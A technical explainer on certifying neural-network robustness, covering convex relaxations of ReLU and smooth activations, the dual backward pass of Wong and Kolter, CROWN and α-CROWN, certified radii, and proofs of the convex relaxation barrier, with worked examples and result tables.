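These are the sides of a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph on [l, u], so it is the smallest sound convex set if the certifier treats each neuron separately and uses only its input range. The box has area u(u − l), the parallelogram has area −lu, and the triangle has half the parallelogram's area. On [−1, 1], the areas are 2, 1 and 0.5.

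The smaller area does not tighten the bound in the two-input network. Raising h lowers the margin, so only the shape's upper side affects the bound, and the parallelogram, the pair of lines and the triangle all have the same upper side. At the worst point, (1, 1), the ReLU's input and output are both 0, but the upper side allows an output of 0.5.

| Shape | Upper limit on z_B | Smallest margin at T = 1.75 | Smallest margin at T = 1.25 |
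|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Zonotope | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Two lines | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Triangle | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| True value | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At T = 1.75, intervals are inconclusive, but the other shapes prove that the network is robust. At T = 1.25, the network is still robust, but none of the shapes can prove it.

With the triangle, the certifier must solve a linear program for each rival class, with a variable for every activation in the network. Finding l and u for the hidden neurons can require solving more linear programs. Wong and Kolter considered conventional solvers impractical for this, so they computed a bound from the program's dual, using one backward pass through a modified network.

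For given l and u, optimizing the slopes of the two lines gives the same bound as the triangle's linear program, because the slopes are the free variables of that program's dual. Solving the full program is therefore useful mainly on small networks, or where a certifier with fixed slopes has failed by a small margin.

None of these rules relates the output of one unstable ReLU to that of another in the same layer. Müller and colleagues warn that the resulting error can grow exponentially with depth. They reduce it with constraints that cover several neurons at once, but these take more computation.

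### The shapes on a random network

An example with two inputs and one unstable neuron is too small to show how much the methods can differ. Wong and Kolter compared them on networks with random weights, two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. With only two inputs, they could cover the allowed square densely with test points and draw the true reachable set.

In one such network with ε = 0.05, the outputs stay within very narrow ranges. The intervals are hundreds of times wider:

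| Output | True range | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | 1.81 to 1.85 | −11.68 to 13.47 |
| Second logit | −1.33 to −1.29 | −16.36 to 11.48 |

In the true set, the first logit exceeds the second by at least 3.10. The interval ranges allow it to fall short by as much as 23.16, so they can't be used to certify the class. The triangle enclosure followed the true set closely. Wong and Kolter attribute the difference partly to the neurons that stay active throughout the square. The triangle rule is exact for these neurons, while intervals lose precision whether or not a neuron is stable.

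They then drew the triangle enclosure for ε = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. It was an extremely good approximation at the smallest size and became much looser as ε grew. A larger ball makes more neurons unstable and widens the input range of those that were already unstable. If l and u both double, the triangle's area quadruples.

The two-input network shows the second effect on its own. Its centre lies exactly where ReLU(x₁ − x₂) switches, so the neuron is unstable however small ε is. The largest true value of z_B is 0.5 + ε, and the triangle's bound is 0.5 + 2ε, which is too high by ε. Wong and Kolter caution against drawing strong conclusions from networks with random weights, and the figures for intervals in particular would differ for a network trained to suit interval bounds.

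### Activation functions other than ReLU

Many current networks use smoother functions than the ReLU. GELU, which GPT and BERT use, multiplies v by the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. Swish, variants of which appear in LLaMA, multiplies v by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). These functions have no kink at which to draw a triangle. They also do not increase everywhere. GELU dips to about −0.17 near v = −0.75, so an interval certifier cannot bound its output simply by applying it to both ends of a range.

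Two lines still work if someone can find them. *CNN-Cert* did so in 2018 for the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the arctangent. The difficulty is that α-CROWN needs a whole family of valid lines to choose from, and until recently experts had to derive such a family by hand for each function. Kern and colleagues replace this work with a general recipe, which they call SLiR. It fixes a slope s and then shifts the line up until it clears the graph. The required offset is

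b(s) = the maximum of f(v) − sv for v between l and u,

and sv + b(s) is then a valid upper line for any s. The lower line uses the minimum instead. An optimiser can therefore vary the slope freely without ever making the bound unsound.

For some functions, the maximum of f(v) − sv has a formula. It lies either at an end of the range or at a point where the slope of f equals s. For the hyperbolic tangent on [−1, 1] with s = 0.5, the slope is 0.5 at v = ±0.881, where f(v) − 0.5v is ±0.266. At the ends, f(v) − 0.5v is ±0.262. The upper line is therefore 0.5v + 0.266, and by symmetry the lower line is 0.5v − 0.266.

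GELU, Swish and Mish have no such formula. For these, SLiR encloses f between two chains of straight segments, then shifts its lines against the chains. It needs only a limit on how steeply f can rise or fall, which restricts how far f can vary between two points where its value is known. It builds the chains once, before the optimisation starts, so each later step only has to compare the ends of segments.

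The optimiser also needs limits on the slopes it tries. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a useful lower line for an unstable ReLU, but the useful range can be much narrower for other functions. For one function and input range that Kern and colleagues plot, it runs only from 0.0571 to 0.1248. For slopes outside the useful range, some other valid line is always at least as tight, and Kern and colleagues found that the optimisation became unstable when they allowed such slopes.

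They tested SLiR on convolutional networks with 100 images each. On MNIST, with ε = 8/255, the numbers of images proved robust after optimisation were:

| Activation | α-CROWN | SLiR | Images that no attack broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Swish | 47 | 76 | 86 |
| Mish | 6 | 66 | 92 |
| LiSHT, v·tanh(v) | 9 | 86 | 95 |

The largest gains are for functions that α-CROWN has to break into simpler parts. It relaxes each part separately, which loosens the bounds and effectively makes the network deeper. On the LiSHT network, the best earlier method proved 11 images robust and SLiR proved 86, a 7.8-fold gain and the largest that Kern and colleagues report. The results changed little for functions where experts had already derived good lines. On two other MNIST networks, α-CROWN and SLiR both proved 33 images with sigmoid activations, and they proved 20 and 21 respectively with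 hyperbolic tangent.

Results on the colour images of CIFAR-10 were weaker. With ε = 1/255, SLiR raised the number of images proved robust from 14 to 21 for GELU and from 5 to 23 for Swish, but neither method proved any images robust on the LiSHT network, although attacks had failed on 56. SLiR also took longer on most of the MNIST networks, for example 5,794 seconds against 3,488 for all the GELU images. Its practical advantage is that adding a new activation function takes very little work. The relaxations for the functions that both tools support take 154 lines of code in SLiR and 1,340 in α-CROWN.

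### Keeping the tilt of a set

So far the allowed inputs have filled a box. Some applications instead limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so the allowed inputs fill a ball of radius ρ. According to the textbook, a disc has a tightest enclosing box but no tightest enclosing polyhedron, since one can always add another face for a tighter fit.

The box fits the ball poorly in high dimensions. In n dimensions, its corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image. Chiu and colleagues identify this as a main weakness of α-CROWN on round balls, because α-CROWN's lines have to hold for combinations of neuron values that only the corners of a box would allow.

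An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, adds an axis-aligned ellipsoid and uses semidefinite programming to derive lines that are valid inside it. But multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN then has to enclose the tilted ellipsoid in another axis-aligned one. For example, if an ellipse is ten times as long as it is wide and is tilted by 45 degrees, SDP-CROWN encloses it in a circle, which is ten times as wide as the ellipse in its narrow direction.

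Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted set. They describe it as the image Wx + b of an ellipsoid of possible values x from the previous layer, and intersect it with the box and the parallel-axis ellipsoid. This description is exact for the weighted sums of the first layer. At later layers, any excess size comes only from the previous layer's set. They also let the slopes of the lines vary more freely than α-CROWN does, since the best slopes for a box may not be the best for a smaller set. Imposing the new constraint exactly would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step, so they replace it with a condition that is sufficient for soundness and quick to check on a graphics processor.

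They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and provably keeps in the same class for every allowed perturbation. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it rose by between 17 and 57.5 percentage points over SDP-CROWN. The largest gain was on an MNIST network with ρ = 0.25:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0% | 2.5 s |
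| SDP-CROWN | 33% | 7.8 s |
| Affine-image propagation | 90.5% | 4.4 s |

Attacks showed that no method could exceed 98.5% on this network. When Chiu and colleagues also split undecided problems into cases and bounded each one, the gains on the five networks rose to between 27 and 63.5 points.

The extra precision sometimes takes more time than this. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy rose from 9% to 39.5%, but the time per image rose from 8 to 25 seconds. The gains were much smaller, between 2 and 11.5 points, on networks trained to limit how fast the output can change with the input, because the older ellipsoids already fitted those networks well. All these results are for round balls. The method can also handle the ℓ∞ ball, but that ball is a box, so intervals describe the input set exactly and there is less lost precision to recover.

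## Computing the worst-case margin with one backward pass

The smallest margin over the triangle enclosure is the solution of a linear program. Number the layers so that h₁ is the perturbed input, vᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢhᵢ + bᵢ is the vector that enters the next layer's ReLUs, and hᵢ₊₁ is what those ReLUs return. The last vector, vₖ, holds the logits. Let c have +1 for the predicted class, −1 for one rival and 0 elsewhere, so that c · vₖ is the margin. The certifier minimises c · vₖ subject to:

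- x − ε ≤ h₁ ≤ x + ε in every coordinate
- vᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢhᵢ + bᵢ for every layer
- h = 0 for each ReLU that is always inactive, and h = v for each that is always active
- h ≥ 0, h ≥ v and h ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l) for each unstable ReLU

For the two-input network on the unit square, the problem has three variables. The certifier minimises T − x₂ − h, where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and h is at least both 0 and x₁ − x₂ and at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The minimum is T − 1.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and h = 0.5.

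Real networks need far larger linear programs, and many of them. Wong and Kolter's MNIST classifier has about 4,800 ReLUs, each with its own variables, and every image needs nine programs, one per rival class. Finding the tightest l and u takes two more programs for each ReLU after the first layer, or more than 3,000 per image. Salman, Yang and colleagues solved all of these programs exactly for a range of networks in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. A certifier that runs during training would also have to solve its programs again after every change to the weights.

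### Why an unfinished answer can still be a proof

A certifier needs only a lower bound on this minimum, and the dual of the linear program gives one. The dual problem is to find non-negative weights for the constraints so that their weighted sum proves the largest possible lower bound.

In the example, adding the constraint h ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 to half of x₁ ≤ 1 and half of x₂ ≤ 1 gives x₂ + h ≤ 1.5, so the margin T − x₂ − h is at least T − 1.5. This bound equals the program's minimum, so no other multipliers can give a better one.

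Worse multipliers still give a valid bound. For example, multiplying the upper constraint on h by 1.2, h ≥ 0 by 0.2, x₁ ≤ 1 by 0.6 and x₂ ≤ 1 by 0.4, then adding the results, gives x₂ + h ≤ 1.6, which is true but looser. With T = 1.75, this guarantees a margin of at least 0.15, which is enough to prove robustness. Multipliers are called dual feasible if they are non-negative and leave the right variables in the sum. Every dual feasible choice proves a lower bound on the margin, so an optimiser working on the dual can stop at any time and still have a valid bound.

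Stopping early on the original program is unsafe because its feasible points give margins at or above the minimum, which can make a network look more robust than it is. With T = 0.9, a solver that stopped at the centre of the square with h = 0 would report a margin of 0.4, although the network has an adversarial example at (1, 0.5).

### The backward recursion

Wong and Kolter proved, in their Theorem 1, that the dual has the form of a network that runs backwards and closely resembles ordinary backpropagation. Write q̂ for the backward value at a ReLU's output and q for the value at its input (they use ν̂ and ν). A positive value means that raising the number at that point lowers the margin. The recursion starts at the logits and alternates two steps:

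qₖ = −c,

q̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀ qᵢ₊₁,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and q then follows from q̂ separately for each ReLU:

| ReLU | Backward value q at its input |
|---|---|
| Always inactive | 0 |
| Always active | q̂ |
| Unstable, with q̂ ≥ 0 | q̂ · u/(u − l) |
| Unstable, with q̂ < 0 | αq̂, for any α from 0 to 1 |

Backpropagation multiplies by 0 or 1 at each ReLU, depending on whether it is active at one particular input. The dual network's bound must hold over the whole ball, so at an unstable ReLU the dual network multiplies by a slope of the triangle instead. If q̂ is positive, a higher h lowers the margin, so the worst case lies on the triangle's upper side, whose slope is u/(u − l). If q̂ is negative, the worst case lies on the lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ v. The free parameter α sets the share of the weight on h ≥ v, with the rest on h ≥ 0. Unlike the wasteful multipliers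 above, the recursion never puts weight on both the upper and lower sides of the same triangle.

Once the backward values reach the input, the lower bound on the margin is

J = −Σ bᵢ · qᵢ₊₁ − x · q̂₁ − ε‖q̂₁‖₁ + Σ l · max(q, 0),

where the first sum runs over the layers and the last over the unstable ReLUs. The first term collects the effect of the network's constants, and the second that of the unaltered input. The third is the most that a perturbation can take away. Changing one input coordinate by ε changes the bound by ε times the size of that coordinate's backward value, and ‖q̂₁‖₁ adds up those sizes. For a Euclidean ball, the Euclidean length of q̂₁ takes its place.

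The last term is the loss introduced by the relaxation. The triangle's upper side crosses the vertical axis at a height of −lu/(u − l). Multiplying that height by q̂ gives a loss of −l · q, which is positive because l is negative. The lower sides pass through the origin, so a ReLU with a negative q̂ adds nothing to this term. If no ReLU is unstable, the term is zero and J is the exact worst margin.

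### The running example by hand

In the two-input network, c is (1, −1), so the backward pass starts with −1 at the logit of A and 1 at the logit of B. The logit of A is constant and passes nothing back. The logit of B is the sum of the two ReLUs, so each of them receives 1. With the unstable ReLU(x₁ − x₂) listed first, the values are:

| Stage | Backward values |
|---|---|
| ReLU outputs, q̂₂ | (1, 1) |
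| ReLU inputs, q₂ | (0.5, 1) |
| Network inputs, q̂₁ | (0.5, 0.5) |

The unstable ReLU has l = −1 and u = 1, so its slope is 0.5. The stable ReLU passes its value on unchanged. The input x₁ enters only the unstable ReLU and receives 0.5. The input x₂ enters the stable ReLU with weight 1 and the unstable one with weight −1, so it receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The only constant is T, which contributes T to J. At the centre, x · q̂₁ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The perturbation term is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and the relaxation term is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Therefore

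J = T − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = T − 1.5,

the same as the linear program's answer. No α enters the calculation because no negative value reaches the unstable ReLU.

In general, some α values affect the bound, and the best ones are not known in advance. Wong and Kolter set every α to u/(u − l), the slope that already applies to positive backward values. An unstable ReLU then multiplies every backward value by the same number, whatever its sign, so the whole backward pass becomes a chain of matrix multiplications. The bound may be looser than the linear program's, but it is always sound.

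### Finding the range of each ReLU

The backward pass needs l and u for every ReLU. Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 finds them one layer at a time, using the same bound.

For the first layer, interval arithmetic is exact because the input coordinates vary independently. For a ReLU in the second layer, the algorithm treats the ReLU's input as the network's output. A vector c that selects this input gives its lower bound l, and −c gives its upper bound u. The calculation uses only the first layer's ranges, which are already known. The calculation for the third layer then uses the ranges of the first two, and so on up to the logits.

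With the fixed choice of α, each layer's ReLUs act as the same diagonal matrix on every c. The algorithm can therefore keep the running products of these matrices and the weights, and extend them one layer at a time. Restarting the backward pass for every layer would repeat much of the work.

This part takes much more computation than the final pass. The algorithm sends one vector through the network for each input coordinate, 784 of them for an MNIST image, and another for each unstable ReLU, starting from that ReLU's layer. Wong and Kolter call this the poorest-scaling part of their method. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet photographs, has 150,528 coordinates, and they call the direct computation completely infeasible at that size.

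Later tools do less of this work. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a program, Luna, that first runs intervals through the network and then makes no backward pass for any ReLU the intervals show to be stable. Luna can also skip all the intermediate passes and rely on the intervals, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

Errors in the ranges carry forward to later layers. Suppose t ranges from −1 to 3, and a ReLU in the next layer receives v = ReLU(t) − 0.5t. The true range of v is 0 to 1.5, so this second ReLU is always active. The lower line for ReLU(t) has slope u/(u − l) = 0.75, which gives v ≥ 0.75t − 0.5t = 0.25t ≥ −0.25. Algorithm 1 therefore finds the range −0.25 to 1.5 and treats the second ReLU as unstable. Its triangle then allows an output of about 0.21 at v = 0, where the real output is 0.

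### The same calculation in Fast-Lin and CROWN

Fast-Lin and CROWN compute the same result without reference to duality, by substituting linear bounds backwards from the margin. For the two-input network, this substitution gave T − 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The input coefficients are the backward values (0.5, 0.5) with reversed signs, and the constant T − 0.5 combines the network's constant with the relaxation term.

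Salman and colleagues showed that Wong and Kolter's method, Fast-Lin and CROWN use the same backward recursion and differ only in their choice of α. Fast-Lin uses the same α as the fast version of Wong and Kolter's method, while CROWN sets α to 1 where u ≥ −l and to 0 elsewhere.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced Fast-Lin and reported that it ran at least a hundred times as fast as methods based on linear programming, with bounds of similar quality. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN and gave its running time for m layers of n neurons as proportional to m²n³. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the running time by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a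 network with more than 10,000 neurons.

### Optimising α

Neither fixed rule is best for every margin. Take t between −1 and 3 again, and let the margin be

m = 0.2 + ReLU(t) − 0.5t.

Its true minimum is 0.2, at t = 0. Replacing the ReLU by the line αt gives the lower bound 0.2 + (α − 0.5)t, and the certifier takes its smallest value over the range of t:

| Rule | α | Lower bound on the margin |
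|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1 | −0.3 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Best choice | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both fixed rules are inconclusive, but the best α gives the exact answer. An optimiser can find this α by following the slope of the bound. At α = 1, the worst t is −1, so lowering α by 0.1 raises the bound by 0.1. After four such steps, α is 0.6 and the bound is 0.1, which already proves the margin is positive.

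In α-CROWN, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Fast and Complete*, 2020) treat every α in the network as an adjustable number, compute how the final bound changes with each, and move them all in the direction that raises it. They clip each α to the range from 0 to 1. LeCates and Wu start from CROWN's slopes and keep separate α values for lower and upper bounds, since the best slopes for one may not suit the other. Each step repeats the full backward pass. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no optimization steps.

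With l and u fixed, optimised slopes can only match the linear program. But α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a program built on the initial ranges, because l and u depend on the α values of earlier layers. For the second-layer ReLU with input v = ReLU(t) − 0.5t, setting α = 0.5 on the first ReLU raises the lower bound on v from −0.25 to 0. This proves that the second ReLU is always active, so the certifier drops its triangle. A linear-programming solver cannot tighten l and u in this way during its run, because treating them as variables would make the program nonlinear.

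Xu and colleagues plotted both bounds for one verification problem. The linear program's bound was much tighter than the backward pass's with unoptimised slopes, but optimising the slopes soon made the backward pass tighter. A new linear program built on the improved ranges was then slightly tighter again. They found that optimising the slopes on a graphics processor can be ten to a hundred times as fast as solving a linear program. The joint problem is not convex, so the optimisation may not find the best α values, but the bound is sound wherever it stops.

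Salman and colleagues' exact solutions show how much better slopes could help. They solved linear programs for every hidden neuron as well as for the final margins, and no choice of α can give a tighter bound than that. On MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the guaranteed limits on test error were:

| Training | ε | One backward pass, fixed α | Exact linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|
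| Ordinary | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% |

Better optimisation could therefore certify up to about 10% more of the test images on the first two networks, but only about 1% more on the third, which training had already adapted to the fast bound. Wong and Kolter likewise found a very small gap between the linear program and their backward pass on their robustly trained MNIST network, and a much larger gap on random and ordinarily trained networks.

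Linear-programming solvers are still useful. *GEAR* (2026) notes that GPU solvers now exist but speed up one large program, whereas bound propagation can handle many small problems in parallel. *Fit-LRP* (2026) computes the final bound exactly on CPUs and can outperform the leading GPU methods on some of the hardest instances. α,β-CROWN, which uses α-CROWN for its bounds, won VNN-COMP again in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, it optimises the hidden ranges and the final bound together, and passes smaller networks to an exact solver along with the resulting ranges.

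### The largest certified ε

So far ε has been fixed in advance. We can also find the largest ε at which the test passes around a given input, called the certified radius. It is a lower bound on the distance from the input to the decision boundary, measured by the largest change in any coordinate. Each rival class has its own radius, and the certified radius is the smallest of them.

In the two-input network with T = 1.25, the triangle's limit on z_B is 0.5 + 2ε, so J = 0.75 − 2ε for ε up to 0.5. The certified radius is therefore 0.375, half the true distance of 0.75.

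Wong and Kolter search for the radius with Newton's method, which uses both the value and the slope of J. In the example, J is −0.25 at ε = 0.5 and falls by 2 for each unit of ε, so Newton's method lowers ε by 0.125 and reaches 0.375 in one step. Larger networks take several steps because l, u and all the slopes change with ε, which makes J nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues instead use binary search, raising ε when certification succeeds and lowering it when certification fails. Ten halvings narrow the starting interval by a factor of about a thousand.

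Exact verifiers use the same kind of search, but each query takes much more computation. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reduces the repeated work by reusing combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that the verifier has already shown to be impossible at larger radii. A combination that is impossible in a large ball is also impossible in any smaller ball around the same input, so the verifier need not rule it out again.

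On the MNIST test images, Wong and Kolter's search took five to six Newton steps per image. For a network trained in the ordinary way, correctly classified images had certified radii of around 0.007, or about 2 of 256 grey levels per pixel. For a network trained to pass the test at ε = 0.1, the radii were about 0.1, or about 25 grey levels per pixel. Misclassified images tended to lie closer to the boundary.

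Part of this difference comes from how tight the bounds are. The enclosure is loose for the ordinary network, so its true distances could be well above 0.007. But PGD with ε = 0.1 had fooled that network on most images, so the true distance for those images is below 0.1. The robustly trained network really is more robust, though by less than the ratio of 0.1 to 0.007 suggests.

For an individual image, the smallest successful perturbation an attack finds is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the certified radius is a lower bound. Salman and colleagues compared the two bounds on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks trained normally or on PGD attacks, the smallest perturbation PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. The ratio was below 1.5 on MNIST networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, and between 1.5 and 2 on all the CIFAR-10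 networks.

The choice of slopes also affects the radius. Zhang and colleagues measured it on 100 images per dataset, each against one randomly chosen rival class, and skipped the misclassified ones:

| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 1.53 s | 3.57 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 8.98 s | 16.66 s |

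CROWN's radii are 21% and 26% larger, and the search takes about twice as long. The CIFAR-10 radius is still less than half a grey level.

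## Why an enclosing set can cross a boundary that the network never crosses

An inconclusive result for a robust network is a false alarm. False alarms start in the hidden layers, where the enclosing set contains points that no input produces. The later layers also transform these points, and because those layers are not linear, such a point can end up with a lower margin than any output the network can produce. Taking the exact convex hull of the final outputs cannot cause a false alarm, because the hull has the same smallest margin as the reachable set.

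### A false point between two spikes

Mao and colleagues, in their work on multi-neuron relaxations, build an example on the layer, introduced earlier, that turns a square of inputs into a triangle with two spikes ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network takes that layer's outputs, u₁ and u₂, and computes

f(u) = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

This takes four ReLUs, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). In the triangle, u₁ + u₂ is at most 1, so f = 2 − u₁ − u₂ is at least 1. On a spike, one coordinate is 0 and contributes 1 to f, so f is at least 1 there too. The true minimum of f is therefore 1.

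The point (1, 1) lies midway between the tips of the spikes, so every convex set that contains the tips also contains (1, 1), where f is 0. A certifier that encloses one layer at a time therefore cannot return a lower bound above 0, however tight its enclosures are. The triangle relaxation returns exactly 0 because it keeps every ReLU's output at or above zero.

To make this a classification problem, let the margin be f − 0.5. The true minimum margin over the square is 0.5, so the network is robust there. The best layer-by-layer lower bound is −0.5, which is inconclusive.

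The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the tips of the spikes. The enclosure allows the midpoint of these inputs, (−1, 0), to produce (1, 1). The real network maps that midpoint to (0.5, 0.5), where f is 1, so running the network on this supposed counterexample reveals no violation.

Later layers cannot remove the extra points that an earlier enclosure includes. To be sound, the constraints on a later layer have to hold for every point in the earlier enclosure, so they must also allow (1, 1) and its output of 0. Mao and colleagues prove a general version of this for a network split in two at any hidden layer. No layer-by-layer convex method can give a lower bound above the smallest value that the second part of the network takes on the convex hull of the points that reach the split. The bound is too low whenever the second part takes a smaller value elsewhere in the hull than it does on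 the points that reach the split.

### The single-neuron barrier

The two-input network from the earlier sections has no such gap. As the inputs cover the unit square, the pair (x₂, h), with h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), fills a triangle, which is already convex. Yet the triangle relaxation gives z_B = x₂ + h an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1, because it constrains h using only the range of v = x₁ − x₂ and doesn't account for x₂ also being a separate term in the sum.

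One extra inequality fixes this. Since x₁ and x₂ are both at most 1, h is at most 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides gives z_B ≤ 1, which is the exact bound. But a single-neuron relaxation can't include this inequality, because it can relate h only to v, not to x₂.

Salman and colleagues put intervals, zonotopes, two-line bounds and the triangle into one framework and showed that they all share a limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. The best possible method in the framework uses the tightest convex set for each activation function separately, which for a ReLU is the triangle. This does not always give the tightest convex set for the whole network.

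Salman and colleagues proved that taking the dual of the original, non-convex problem gives the same bound as relaxing the ReLUs first and then taking the dual, although it had looked as though it might give a better one. The dual replaces each equation h = ReLU(v) with a penalty for breaking it. Once the penalties are fixed, each ReLU contributes a linear function of its input and output, and a linear function has the same minimum on a graph as on the graph's convex hull. For a ReLU, that hull is the triangle used in the relaxation, so the dual includes the relaxation implicitly.

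To measure how much the barrier matters, they compared the best single-neuron bounds, from the exact linear programs described earlier, with the results of an exact solver that had a time limit of 3,600 seconds. Where the solver ran out of time, the true error lies somewhere between the errors it confirmed and the limit it could guarantee. These are the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

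| Training | ε | Errors confirmed | Exact solver's limit | Best single-neuron limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.05 | 6.11% | 11.38% | 23.29% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.2 | 36.33% | 36.33% | 37.50% |

For the network trained on PGD attacks at ε = 0.1, the last two columns differ by 27 percentage points. So at least 27% of the test images are provably robust, but no single-neuron method can certify them.

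Better optimisation of single-neuron bounds closes only part of the gap to the exact solver's limit. At ε = 0.05, replacing the fast backward pass with exact linear programs lowered the guaranteed limit from 33.09% to 23.29%, which closed 45% of the gap.

The barrier does not apply to methods outside the framework, such as semidefinite relaxations. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it while still treating one ReLU at a time. It relaxes the ReLU over the individual inputs to its weighted sum instead of over the sum alone, which yields the missing inequality h ≤ 1 − x₂ for the two-input network. Other methods constrain several neurons jointly, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) does so only for a small selection of neurons, to save time.

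### No network for the maximum suits the triangle

Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle fails on max(x₁, x₂) for every network that computes this function, not just x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). By their strict standard, the triangle fails unless its lower and upper bounds are exact on every box of inputs in the domain.

The proof starts by supposing that some finite ReLU network meets this standard. Such a network has finitely many flat pieces. Somewhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ there must then be a point with a small square around it in which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. ReLUs that switch along the same line can be merged, because a weighted sum of them equals a linear term plus one ReLU, and the merger never loosens the triangle's bounds. Repeating this layer by layer reduces the network, on the small square, to

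b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + α ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The only choice of numbers that gives the maximum is the running example, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle's upper bound on it is too high by half the square's side length, so the original network cannot have met the standard.

This result is surprising because the maximum is easy to bound by other means. It never decreases as an input rises, so its largest value on a box is always at the top corner. By contrast, Baader and colleagues show that every piecewise linear function of one input that is convex or monotone can be computed by some network for which the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds.

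The words "every box" also matter, because a small change to the network can make the upper bound exact on one fixed box. On the unit square, z_B never exceeds 1, so replacing it with 1 − ReLU(1 − z_B), which caps it at 1, doesn't change its values. The original z_B can still reach 1.5 under the triangle relaxation, but a ReLU's output is never negative, so the upper bound on the capped logit is exactly 1. On the smaller square where both inputs run from 0 to 0.5, however, the cap has no effect, and the bound is 0.75 while the true maximum is 0.5.

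### Joint constraints and the universal barrier

A certifier that encloses a whole layer at once, instead of one neuron at a time, gets the exact answer for the two-input network. But even the strongest such method, which computes the exact convex hull of every layer's inputs and outputs, fails on the spike example. Mao and colleagues studied this method to test whether joint constraints could overcome the barrier altogether given enough computing time, as researchers had hoped. The method is also far too slow to use on a large network.

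They also show that its error can be as large as one likes, even with a single input. Let x run from −1 to 1, and let the first layer produce

u₁ = x + 1,  u₂ = ReLU(x).

The outputs trace a bent path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and on to (2, 1). Now pick any positive number E and let the next layers compute

2E|u₁ − 1| + 2E|u₂ − 0.5|.

This quantity is at least E everywhere on the path, but it is 0 at (1, 0.5), the midpoint of the path's two ends. The convex hull contains that midpoint, so a lower bound that holds over the whole hull can be at most 0, which is at least E below the true minimum on the path.

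Mao and colleagues prove a second version, in which the computed range can be any number of times wider than the true range. They do so because a large E may only reflect the scale of the outputs, and an error of 1,000 matters little if the outputs themselves run into the thousands. They choose a first layer whose outputs all satisfy u₁(u₁ + u₂ − 1) = 0, although the product is positive inside the hull. The later layers approximate a large multiple of this product, so the true outputs stay close to zero while the computed range grows with the multiple.

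A certifier could also handle several consecutive layers together. If it handles all of them together, it computes the convex hull of the network's final outputs. Its answer is then exact, but getting it requires solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues prove that handling any smaller fixed share of the layers together, even 99%, does not guarantee an exact answer.

The proof pads the network with layers that copy their input unchanged. The spike network has five layers if weighted sums and ReLUs count separately, two that produce the spikes and three that compute f. Adding seven copying layers after the spikes brings the total to twelve. If the certifier can handle half of a network's layers jointly, it now handles six at a time, but no six consecutive layers include both a layer that produces the spikes and one that computes f. The false point (1, 1) passes through the copying layers,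 and f is again 0.

The result also covers the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. Layers with these functions cannot simply copy a value, so the proof uses layers that keep a false point exactly midway between two real ones. Mao and colleagues call the general result the universal convex barrier. They formalised all their theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

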